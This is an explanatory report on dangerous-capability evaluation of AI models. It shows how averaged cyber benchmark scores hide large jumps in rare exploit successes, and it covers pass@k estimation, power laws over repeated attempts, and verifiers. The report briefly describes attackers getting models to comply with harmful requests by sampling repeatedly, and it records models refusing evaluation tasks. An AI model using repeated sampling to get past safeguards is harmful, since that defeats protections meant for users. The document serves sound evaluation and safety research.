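# When small benchmark gains hide order-of-magnitude jumps in rare-success rates

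## How an evaluation turns attempts into a score

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of problems, lets it work on them under fixed conditions, checks the results and combines them into a score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model. Governments and safety researchers also use them to look for signs that a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks. For that purpose, one successful attempt to take over a system can matter a great deal, even if the model fails almost every other time and the success barely changes the score.

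A task is one problem, with a rule that decides whether a model has solved it. An attempt is one independent run of a model on a task (also called a trial, run, rollout or epoch). Models pick their words partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can have different results, and evaluators often run several. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, on one task or across many. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators use to compare models. Its aggregate score is a single number for the whole set, usually the mean success rate over its tasks.

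### One evaluation from start to finish

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested a range of models on 39 capture-the-flag challenges. In each, the solver has to find the weakness in a small, purpose-built system and recover a hidden string of text, the flag. The challenges come from a benchmark introduced in *Cybench* (2024), which took its tasks from professional-level competitions between human teams and used the time of the first human solve to get a wide spread of difficulty.

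A model only produces text. To let it act, evaluators wrap it in a harness, or scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, and repeats this until the model submits an answer or hits a limit. This harness gave the model a command line, Python and a tool for submitting flags. On each attempt, the model could submit up to three flags and use up to $2.10 of computation, and an attempt that exceeded this budget counted as a failure. A program compared each submitted flag with the correct one. Each model made three attempts at each of the 39 tasks, 117 in all. Kassianik and colleagues averaged the three results for each task, then averaged those figures across all the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 94.1%.

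The 94.1% depends on all of those choices, and other evaluators choose differently. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, nine models each made ten attempts at each of 71 private capture-the-flag tasks, for 6,390 attempts in total. Models could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments they read and write) per attempt and submit any number of flags. The institute reported the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in its ten attempts, a form of the measure pass@k. The newest model from each developer reached 55%. Even on identical tasks, that figure would not be comparable with a mean success rate, because a task solved once in ten attempts counts in full under the institute's measure but only as a tenth under a mean.

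### What the average leaves out

Suppose two hypothetical models, A and B, each make four attempts at five tasks.

| Task | What the model must do | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a message behind a weak cipher | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| 2 | Find a password in a practice system | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 3 | Crash a program, with a description of its flaw | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
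| 4 | Crash a program, without a description | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 5 | Turn a flaw into control of a program | 0 of 4 (0%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| | Aggregate score (mean of the five rates) | 60% | 60% |
| | Cost of all 20 attempts | $24 | $60 |

Both models score 60%, although neither has a 60% success rate on any task. Only model B has ever taken control of a program. That success added five points to its score, the same amount it lost by failing once to find a password, because the mean weights every task equally regardless of how much harm a success would enable. The score also leaves out cost, which was $2 per success for A and $5 for B.

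The same thing happens with real scores. Kassianik and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 76.2%. DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 76.1% when they counted only the challenges it solved within the first $0.80 of each attempt. The two models would be nearly tied on a leaderboard, but each solved challenge cost $3.18 with Claude and $1.03 with DeepSeek.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, tentatively suggests that the average might be enough if either every task is equally valuable or the tasks have the same order of difficulty for all models. Dangerous capabilities plainly don't meet the first condition. Under the second, if a model either always solves a task or never does, you can tell from its score how far up the list of tasks it got. You can't tell this once models succeed only some of the time. Models A and B fit the same order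 of difficulty and have the same average, but they differ on the one task that would worry anybody.

A low score can also have little to do with ability. In the Kassianik evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts before using a tool. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 attempts and scored 9.4%, or 11 of 117, so it found the flag every time it did not refuse. It may have refused the harder tasks more often, but the score doesn't show whether it did. One of the nine models in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation also failed to engage in about 30% of its attempts.

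Grading errors can lower a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after repairs to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive harness. The article also advises that if a model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the task is most likely broken. This is reasonable advice for a developer debugging a test suite, but it can mislead anyone looking for rare successes, because a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts will usually fail all 100 too.

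The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies from ten jurisdictions. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends mean accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. The network also considers summary statistics insufficient on their own and asks evaluators to keep full logs.

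### The kinds of evaluation that recur

Most of the evidence on rare success comes from cybersecurity, where evaluations range roughly from practice puzzles, called capture-the-flag challenges, to full attacks. Between these is vulnerability reproduction, which uses flaws in real software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. The model receives the program's code and a description of the flaw, and must produce a proof-of-concept crash, an input that triggers the flaw without giving an attacker control. An automatic check runs the input on the program before and after its repair, and the input passes if only the unrepaired version crashes. This check takes little effort but is imperfect. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) points out that an input can pass by triggering a different flaw from the one described.

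Exploit development is more demanding, because a working exploit must turn a flaw into control that the attacker should not have. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests this on 898 real vulnerabilities, and each test environment contains a secret that the model can read only after gaining such control. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, where the model must carry out a multi-step attack to reach a goal such as control of the whole network. Evaluators can count the steps the model completes or only the complete attacks, and the same model can look quite different depending on which they count.

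Software-agent tasks come from ordinary programming work. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix problems reported in public Python projects, and a solution passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking others. Terminal-Bench has longer technical tasks, such as building the Linux kernel from source.

The best-known benchmark in research mathematics is FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI. *First Proof* (2026) describes it as several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours to days. The answers are exact numbers or expressions, so a program can grade them without anyone reading a proof. Models scored about 2% when it launched in December 2024, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. It states them in the formal language Lean and counts a question as solved only when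 a proof checker accepts the submission. A proof resembles an exploit in that it is hard to find but easy to check, and one success is enough.

Benchmarks of all these kinds become saturated, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that they no longer separate models. The real maximum is often below 100%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of CyberGym tasks have descriptions too vague to solve as intended. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its vulnerabilities allow the required kind of control. Benchmarks can also saturate quickly. The best combinations of model and harness solved around 20% of CyberGym in the original 2025 paper, and a year later Epoch AI judged the benchmark essentially saturated.

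When a model is close to a benchmark's maximum score, only the hardest tasks remain unsolved, so a large improvement in ability raises the score only slightly. Epoch AI found an example that matters for policy. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on cyber benchmarks. The two models looked similar partly because some tests used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, but also because many of the benchmarks were close to saturated. Newer benchmarks that were further from saturation, including ExploitGym, showed a wide gap between the two models in exploit development.

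### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is for

Most evaluations help people choose or improve a product. A dangerous-capability evaluation supports a decision about safeguards: whether to release a model, to whom, and with what restrictions. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says such an evaluation should assess what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish and how much closer it brings that actor to a specified harm. The result depends on what the actor already has, so a novice and a state agency get different things from the same model.

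Which attempts matter depends on how the model is used. A company that puts a model in charge of customer refunds cares how often an ordinary customer is well served, so the average over typical attempts is about the right measure. But a determined attacker can run the model a thousand times and discard 999 failures, provided that attempts use few resources, a success is recognisable, and failures don't reveal the attack. Work on a private copy of a program can meet all three conditions. On a live network the third is doubtful, since a clumsy attempt may alert the defenders. The case against averages is weaker in such settings, because a typical attempt remains informative even about an attacker.

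A determined user will also try to get more out of the model than a plain question would. Evaluators try to do the same through elicitation, using better prompts, tools, harnesses and larger budgets. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have. Weak elicitation therefore understates what skilled or malicious users could obtain. A small budget alone can cause this. In the institute's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite were solved only when the model could use ten million tokens or more. An evaluation with a tighter limit would have recorded those tasks as failures.

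For this reason, developers and researchers tend to treat evaluation results as lower bounds. OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), aims to approximate everything an adversary could extract, but still treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly says that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the harm in the worst possible case.

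An evaluation could instead drop averages and look for the best result a model has ever achieved. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this approach in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They argue that large samples are needed only for measuring average performance, and that a few long, closely studied attempts at real-world tasks give earlier warning of what is becoming possible. They acknowledge that when the chance of success is low, a single success shows that something is feasible but does little to predict the next attempt. They therefore recommend reporting success per dollar or over many attempts alongside the best case.

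An attacker may be able to use a model that succeeds once in ten attempts but have no use for one that succeeds once in ten thousand. Neither a benchmark average nor a single impressive demonstration reveals this difference. A success is rare here if it comes in at most a few of every hundred attempts. When does an average mislead about rare, serious successes, and what should replace or accompany it? Safeguards tied to an average may come too late, and tying them to one lucky run may restrict a model that hardly anyone could use to do harm.

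## How a small rise in an average can hide a large rise in rare successes

In April 2026 Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on two cybersecurity tests that give very different impressions of the improvement. On CyberGym, a model has to reproduce a known flaw by making a program crash. Each model tried each of the 1,507 tasks once. Opus 4.6 solved 67% and Mythos Preview 83%, which is a solid improvement but doesn't suggest a new level of danger.

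The other test used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

The CyberGym gap may be smaller than 16 points. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 later that month, it revised Opus 4.6's score from 66.6% to 73.8% because it had changed the harness settings to draw out more of the model's ability. Mythos Preview leads the revised score by about 9 points, though the true gap could be somewhat larger if Mythos Preview's 83% came from the old settings. The change of settings moved Opus 4.6's average by seven points, almost half the original gap.

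### Does the Firefox comparison hold up?

"Several hundred attempts" is an imprecise figure to compare with an exact count. The system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a stricter version of the test. Anthropic sorted the known crashes into 50 categories and ran five attempts per category, 250 in all. It gave the model the crashes and a copy of the JavaScript engine, without the browser's sandbox and other defences that a real attacker would also have to get past. An attempt scored 1 for a working exploit, 0.5 for partial control and 0 for no progress.

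The card shows the results as a chart. According to *Firefox 147*, a web page that transcribes the chart's values, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit in 0.8% of attempts (2 of 250) and Mythos Preview in 72.4% (181 of 250), so the informal comparison was fair. The ratio is about 90, but it is uncertain because Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice. A third success would have lowered the ratio to about 60, and a single success would have raised it to 181.

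The bigger problem is that the 250 attempts covered fewer than 250 different problems. Five attempts started from each category, and the model had to survey all the available crashes and choose the most promising one. Anthropic found that almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, wherever it had started, so it ran the test again without them. Mythos Preview's rate of working exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, and Opus 4.6's fell to about zero. Across the tests, Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct flaws, and Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably.

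The same experiment therefore supports both "ninety times as often" and "four flaws instead of one". The 72.4% measures reliability, in that Mythos Preview will usually find and exploit a suitable flaw among many unsuitable ones. It does not mean that the model can exploit 72% of browser flaws. The higher success rate matters most to an attacker who needs only one way in, while the number of flaws exploited matters more for estimating how many of the world's known flaws have just become dangerous.

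Oddly, removing the two flaws raised the rate at which a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained at least partial control, from 4.4% to 12.0%. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic guessed that Sonnet had recognised the same two flaws as promising but could not exploit them, and that it explored the other flaws more deeply once those two were gone. If that's right, a success rate can depend on which distractions a test contains as well as on the model's ability.

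### The same 16 points in two places on the scale

Firefox 147 is a single program, so a broader test is needed. In ExploitGym, which starts roughly where CyberGym stops, the model receives an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into a working exploit. *ExploitGym* gave each model one attempt of up to two hours at each of 898 flaws, with standard defences switched off. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 (1.7%) and Mythos Preview on 157 (17.5%).

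This rise is about 16 points, the same as the original rise on CyberGym. But 83 is only 1.24 times 67, while 157 is more than ten times 15.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Difference | Ratio | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, as first reported | 67% | 83% | 16 points | 1.24 | 1.5 → 1.2 |
| CyberGym, Opus 4.6 revised | 73.8% | 83% | 9 points | 1.12 | 1.4 → 1.2 |
| ExploitGym | 1.7% | 17.5% | 16 points | 10.5 | 60 → 6 |
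| Firefox 147, working exploits | 0.8% | 72.4% | 72 points | 90 | 125 → 1.4 |

The last column shows why the ratio matters to an attacker. Someone working through the ExploitGym flaws in random order would need about 60 attempts per exploit with Opus 4.6 and about six with Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, a gain of the same 16 points saves about a third of an attempt per success.

Ratios can also mislead. A rise from one success in ten million attempts to one in a million is tenfold, but probably useless to anyone. When success rates are high, the ratio of failure rates is more informative than the ratio of success rates. In the CyberGym results as first reported, Mythos Preview failed about half as often as Opus 4.6 (17% against 33%), which would matter a lot to someone who needed a dependable tool. Log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near both 0% and 100%, is one way to account for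 both ends.

One objection to the tenfold figure is that the two models did not get quite the same instructions. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that all models ran with identical prompts, but according to *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview had its prompting adjusted through an additional file. That might explain some of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it. Extra time would not have helped the older model catch up. With six hours per flaw, Opus 4.6 levelled off at roughly 15 exploits within the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours.

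The ratio also depends on what counts as a success. A model gets credit on ExploitGym only if it exploits the flaw it was given, and models quite often exploited a different one. Counting those successes too raises the totals to 36 for Opus 4.6 and 226 for Mythos Preview, and the ratio falls to about six. This may be a better measure of danger, since an attacker doesn't care which flaw works. But when the researchers repeated the successful tasks with standard defences switched on, none of Opus 4.6's 15 exploits still worked, while 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 did.

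Some of the flaws probably cannot be exploited. If 65% are exploitable, which is the midpoint of the range ExploitGym's creators gave Epoch AI, the success rates among those flaws are 2.6% and 26.9%. The difference grows from 16 percentage points to 24, but the ratio stays the same. Impossible tasks shrink the differences between benchmark scores without changing their ratios, so ratios are worth looking at when nobody knows how many tasks are solvable.

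CyberGym and ExploitGym can be compared fairly directly because ExploitGym's 520 flaws in ordinary application programs come mainly from CyberGym's collection. Successful exploits of these flaws rose from 12 to 107, about ninefold, while the rate of reproducing a crash on CyberGym rose by a quarter at most.

### The arithmetic of a hidden jump

CyberGym and ExploitGym are separate benchmarks, so comparing their results shows the contrast. The contrast is harder to see when a single score combines ordinary and severe tasks.

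Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Ninety are ordinary, and ten are severe, meaning that a success would enable serious harm. The old model solves ordinary tasks 70% of the time and severe ones 0.2% of the time. The new model solves them 72% and 6% of the time. The aggregate scores are:

Old model: 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 0.2% = 63.0%

New model: 0.9 × 72% + 0.1 × 6% = 65.4%

The score has risen by 2.4 points, and severe successes have become thirty times as common.

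The aggregate score averages the success rates of the different groups of tasks, weighting each group by its share of the tasks. Because the shares stay fixed, each group's contribution to the change in the score is its share times the change in its success rate. Here the ordinary tasks contribute 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points and the severe tasks contribute 0.1 × 5.8 = 0.58 points, so the two-point gain on ordinary tasks raises the score about three times as much as the thirtyfold jump on severe tasks.

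The masking looks worse in relative terms. The new score divided by the old score is a weighted average of the groups' growth factors, where each group's weight is its share of the old score, *w* × *r* divided by that score. The severe tasks supplied 0.02 of the old 63.02 points, about one part in 3,000, so multiplying their success rate by thirty raises the whole score by less than 1%. Gains from rates near zero are easy to miss because the group's weight is small both because it has few tasks and because the model almost never solved them.

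Working backwards from the score doesn't help much. All of the following fit a rise from 63.0% to 65.4%:

| What happened | Ordinary tasks | Severe tasks | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 0.2% | 63.0% |
| Both groups improved | 72% | 6% | 65.4% |
| Only ordinary tasks improved | 72.6% | 0.2% | 65.4% |
| Only severe tasks improved | 70% | 24% | 65.4% |
| Ordinary tasks got worse | 61.6% | 100% | 65.4% |

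The last row is far-fetched, but the aggregate score doesn't rule it out. If you assume that the model didn't get worse at ordinary tasks, the severe rate can have risen by at most the change in the score divided by the severe tasks' share of the benchmark. Here that is 2.4 / 0.1 = 24 points, which is too loose a limit to be reassuring. If half the tasks were severe instead of a tenth, the same change in the score would limit the rise to about 5 points.

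Publishing the severe group's results separately solves this part of the problem, but only with enough attempts. With one attempt per task, the new model would fail all ten severe tasks about 54% of the time (0.94^10). An evaluator could easily record zero successes for both models and report no change.

### Where real evaluations lose the signal

ExploitGym's small severe group is its 193 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. These are the hardest for models to exploit, and ExploitGym treats success on them as an especially important sign of advanced ability. Opus 4.6 exploited one and Mythos Preview exploited twelve. This twelvefold rise added 11 successes across the benchmark's 898 tasks, which accounts for 1.2 of the 16 percentage points gained in the total score.

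Ranking models by their totals can even put them in the wrong order. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120 flaws overall, compared with Mythos Preview's 157, but 22 of them were in the kernel, compared with Mythos Preview's 12. Mythos Preview would rank as more dangerous under a threshold based on the total, but GPT-5.5 would rank higher under one based on kernel exploits. These counts are small and come from single attempts, so the kernel ordering might change if the test were repeated.

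A saturated benchmark, where both models solve every task, can hide a jump completely. In the April tests, Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench challenges in each of ten attempts. According to *Section 3*, another page of transcribed chart values, Opus 4.6 also scored 100%. The two models therefore had the same score, even though Opus 4.6 almost never exploited the Firefox flaws and Mythos Preview usually did. In a mixed benchmark, tasks that both models always solve hide only part of the jump. They shrink the rise in the average because they count in the total but add nothing to the change. Adding 50 such tasks to the 100 in the example above would cut the rise from 2.4 points to 1.6.

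CyberGym was already close to this state. Epoch AI notes that frontier models cause a crash at least 95% of the time when any crash counts as a success, and suspects that the instructions don't make it clear enough that models must trigger the described flaw. Some of the remaining room for improvement may therefore depend more on targeting the right flaw than on skill at attacking software.

A test can also hide a rise in rare successes by counting an attempt as successful before anything harmful has happened. CyberGym counts a crash as a success, which is sensible for what Wang and colleagues built it to measure, but a model that can only crash the program gets the same full marks as one that could go on to take it over. When a benchmark mixes severe tasks with easy ones, anyone with the results for each task can separate them, but regrouping CyberGym's results would not reveal a rise in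 working exploits because none of its tasks required one.

The Firefox test shows how much this matters because it records two levels of success for the same attempts. Anthropic had added results for newer models by July 2026.

| Model | At least partial control | Working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% |
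| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% |

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the rate of at least partial control rose by about a quarter, while working exploits became six times as common. Opus 5 is slightly ahead of Mythos Preview on the rate of at least partial control but 20 points behind on working exploits. In the version without the two best flaws, Mythos Preview's working exploits fell by a factor of sixteen, but its rate of at least partial control rose slightly, from 84.0% to 85.2%, so an evaluator who recorded only that rate would have missed the drop.

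Anthropic found the same pattern in an internal test on about 830 entry points into open-source programs, where the model must find a flaw by itself and exploit it as far as it can. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 got at least a crash on nearly equal shares of targets, 79.4% and 80.0%, but Opus 5 took full control of the program on 4 targets and Mythos 5 on 13. By September, a newer model, Mythos 5.1, got at least a crash on 78.7% of targets and full control on 17. The rise from 13 to 17 could well be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between 4 and 13. The test shows these differences because it grades results by severity.

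In April, the Firefox test showed a ninetyfold difference between two models. Five months later, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of the 250 attempts, which left almost no room for the test to distinguish between newer models.

### When an average is good enough

An average can sometimes show a large rise in rare successes. ExploitGym's overall score is an average, and the ratio between the two models' scores clearly shows the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. This is because every task requires a working exploit and the starting rate was low enough for a tenfold rise to be obvious. An average is also adequate if success rates on ordinary and severe tasks rise by about the same factor, since the score then rises by that factor too. This can't continue for long when the ordinary rate is already 70%, because that rate can grow by a factor of at most 1.43 before it reaches 100%.

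A broad average can also show improvement clearly. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Whether that counts as a break in the trend is disputed. Much of the rise came from newer, unsaturated tests, including ExploitGym and the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges.

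Epoch's index still omitted one of the most serious results. In "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and every other model had failed all ten. Epoch could not include this result because its index used the average number of steps a model completed, which the institute had not published for Mythos Preview.

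## Success over repeated attempts: pass@k

An attacker who needs the Cooling Tower attack to work only once can ignore Mythos Preview's seven failures. What matters is the chance of at least one success in however many attempts the attacker can make. Evaluators call this chance pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. For one task, therefore:

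pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a single attempt, pass@1 is just p. With more attempts, a difference between two very low success rates becomes easy to see:

| Attempts (k) | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 9.6 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 99.996% | 1.6 |

The rise from 0.1% to 1% adds less than one point to pass@1 but 54 points to pass@100. The gain is smaller at 1,000 attempts because pass@k, like any other score, can't rise much once it is near 100%. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let Gains FADE* that each value of k is sensitive to a different range of difficulty. Roughly, pass@100 separates tasks with success rates around 1% and barely reflects differences far above or below that.

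For a whole benchmark, evaluators calculate pass@k for each task and then take the mean. Putting the benchmark's average success rate into the formula instead can give a very different result. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 10%. The first succeeds on every task 10% of the time, so its pass@50 is over 99%. The second always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass@50 is still 10%, but the formula would give over 99% for it too. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that using the average success rate always gives an upper limit on pass@k, which a benchmark reaches only if all its tasks are equally hard for the model.

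### Estimating pass@k from a batch of attempts

The usual method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested it on 164 hand-written Python problems, each with unit tests, which run the model's code and compare its output with the correct output. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems when given one attempt at each and 70.2% when given 100 attempts at each.

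The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts and see whether any succeeds, but this gives only a yes or no for each task, so the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts per problem. From n attempts with c successes, they estimated:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a items. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. With 20 attempts, 2 successes and k = 5, there are 15,504 possible groups of five, of which 8,568 contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 8,568/15,504 = 0.447.

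Plugging the observed success rate of 10% into the simple formula gives 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.410. This is lower because the simple formula draws the five attempts with replacement, so the same failure can come up twice. Without replacement, drawing one failure leaves 17 failures among 19 attempts, a slightly smaller share than 18 of 20, so five failures in a row are less likely.

If p really is 10%, the true pass@5 is 0.410, which the plug-in formula happens to match here. Over many batches of 20 attempts at this task, though, the plug-in estimates would average only 0.378, while those from Chen and colleagues' formula would average 0.410. The plug-in average is too low because an unlucky batch lowers the estimate by more than an equally lucky batch raises it. Chen and colleagues found that some of this shortfall remains even when n is more than five times k. The shortfall shrinks as n grows, so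 a model can seem to improve just because somebody ran more attempts.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the estimator requires independent attempts and an n reasonably large compared with k. When n equals k, the estimator counts the tasks with at least one success, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its ten attempts per task. This estimate is unbiased but noisier than one from a larger n. If no attempt succeeds, the estimate is zero for every k, even if the model would succeed once in a thousand attempts.

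Pass@k also depends on the sampling settings. For one small Codex model, the best temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. More randomness makes a typical attempt worse but the attempts more varied, and only one has to succeed for pass@100. An evaluator who picks settings that maximize pass@1 may therefore underestimate what a user could get from many attempts.

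### Why more attempts keep solving more tasks

On any one task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with k. At p = 10%, that chance is 35% after ten attempts and 0.5% after fifty. But researchers had found that across whole benchmarks, the share of failures falls much more slowly, following a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true.

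The data came from Pythia models attempting 128 mathematics problems and from attempts to make several leading models comply with 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected. The overall failure rate fell more slowly because a small share of tasks had extremely low success rates. After k attempts, the model has probably solved most tasks whose per-attempt success rate p is well above 1/k and few of those with p well below it. The share of tasks still unsolved is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/k, and how fast it falls depends on how many tasks have p close to zero.

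Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, the power law appears exactly when the distribution of p has a power-law tail near zero. If the density of tasks near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure share is proportional to k^(−b) at large k. The theorem is stated for the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the failure share when that share is small. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the average failure share is 1/(k+1), or about 9% after ten attempts. By comparison, a task with the average success rate of 50% would fail all ten attempts only about 0.1% of the time. If b is 0.5, making ten times as many attempts cuts failures only to about a third.

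So a task that is still unsolved after 100 attempts may well be solvable. The model might solve it once in 300 attempts or once in a million. A run of 100 failures barely distinguishes the two, because it happens about 72% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second. If a power law holds, there is also no obvious point at which to stop, because with each tenfold increase in attempts the model solves a further share of the remaining tasks.

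Pass@k can also help spot a jump. If a new model is ten times as likely as the old one to solve each hard task, it will do about as well on those tasks with ten attempts as the old model did with a hundred. Comparing how many attempts each model needs to reach the same score can therefore be more informative than comparing their scores at a single value of k.

The power law breaks down if no tasks have success rates close to zero. In the harmful-request data, attackers got Llama 3 8B Instruct to comply with every request within the allowed attempts, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law. If some tasks are truly impossible, the curve levels off below 100%. Probably only 60–70% of ExploitGym's flaws are exploitable in the required way, so pass@k there should never rise much above that. Distinguishing such a ceiling from a slow power law could take a great many attempts.

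Pass@k also gives every task the same number of attempts, which an attacker with many possible targets has no reason to do. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) prove in *More Bang for the Buck* that the way to solve as many tasks as possible is to try each once, drop those solved and then cycle through the rest, because each failure is evidence that a task is hard. With an almost unlimited supply of targets, an attacker using this strategy would need about 1/pass@1 attempts per success, where pass@1 is the average over all the targets. So pass@k is most relevant to an attacker who needs to get into a particular system, while the average single-attempt rate on severe tasks matters more for an opportunist.

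### One success or success every time

Other users need a model to work every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. For one task with success rate p, it is p^k, and the unbiased estimate from c successes in n attempts is C(c, k) / C(n, k). The benchmark tests agents that handle requests from simulated customers of shops and airlines. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

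Even 25% is much higher than the figure of about 2% (0.61^8) we would expect if every task had a 61% success rate. GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others, which its 61% average doesn't show.

Pass@k and pass^k can rank models in opposite orders. In *Bank-World* (2026), a Gemini model and an Opus model each made eight attempts at 25 banking tasks. Gemini solved 19 tasks at least once but none every time, while Opus solved 17 at least once and 6 every time. The difference between 19 and 17 could easily be chance, but the one between 0 and 6 probably isn't. A bank would surely prefer Opus, but someone who needed only one success and could discard the failures might choose Gemini.

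Pass^k is almost useless for detecting rare successes, because pass^8 stays effectively zero when p rises from 0.1% to 1%. It matters for security when an attacker wants to run a tool unattended many times and can't tolerate failures. For an attacker who gets a single chance at a live network, pass@1 is the right measure.

### Someone has to recognise the success

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts works, even if the user can't tell which one. Chen and colleagues compare this to having an oracle pick the best attempt. They found that Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when they picked the answer using the unit tests, but only 44.5% when they picked the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability. Picking by probability instead of with the tests lost about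 five-sixths of the gain from the extra attempts.

Taking a vote among the attempts doesn't solve this problem. As Bay and Yearick explain, more attempts make the model's most common answer more certain to win, and a correct answer that appears in 1% of attempts is seldom the most common. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier findings that voting and reward models (models trained to score answers) both stop improving well below pass@k.

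To benefit from rare successes, a user needs a good way to recognise them, called a verifier. Exploits and formal proofs are easy to check, but when checking requires a slow, expensive experiment, pass@k can greatly overstate how useful the model is.

The verifier can also be wrong. Suppose it accepts 1% of failed attempts. An impossible task would then have a 63% chance of appearing solved within 100 attempts, the same as a task with a true success rate of 1% under a perfect verifier. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on image generators, proposes counting a task as solved only if at least two attempts pass. This helps when false passes are much rarer than one in k attempts. But in this example it would cut both figures from 63% to 26%, so the two tasks would still look equally solvable. When only a few attempts pass, it makes more sense for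 someone to read them.

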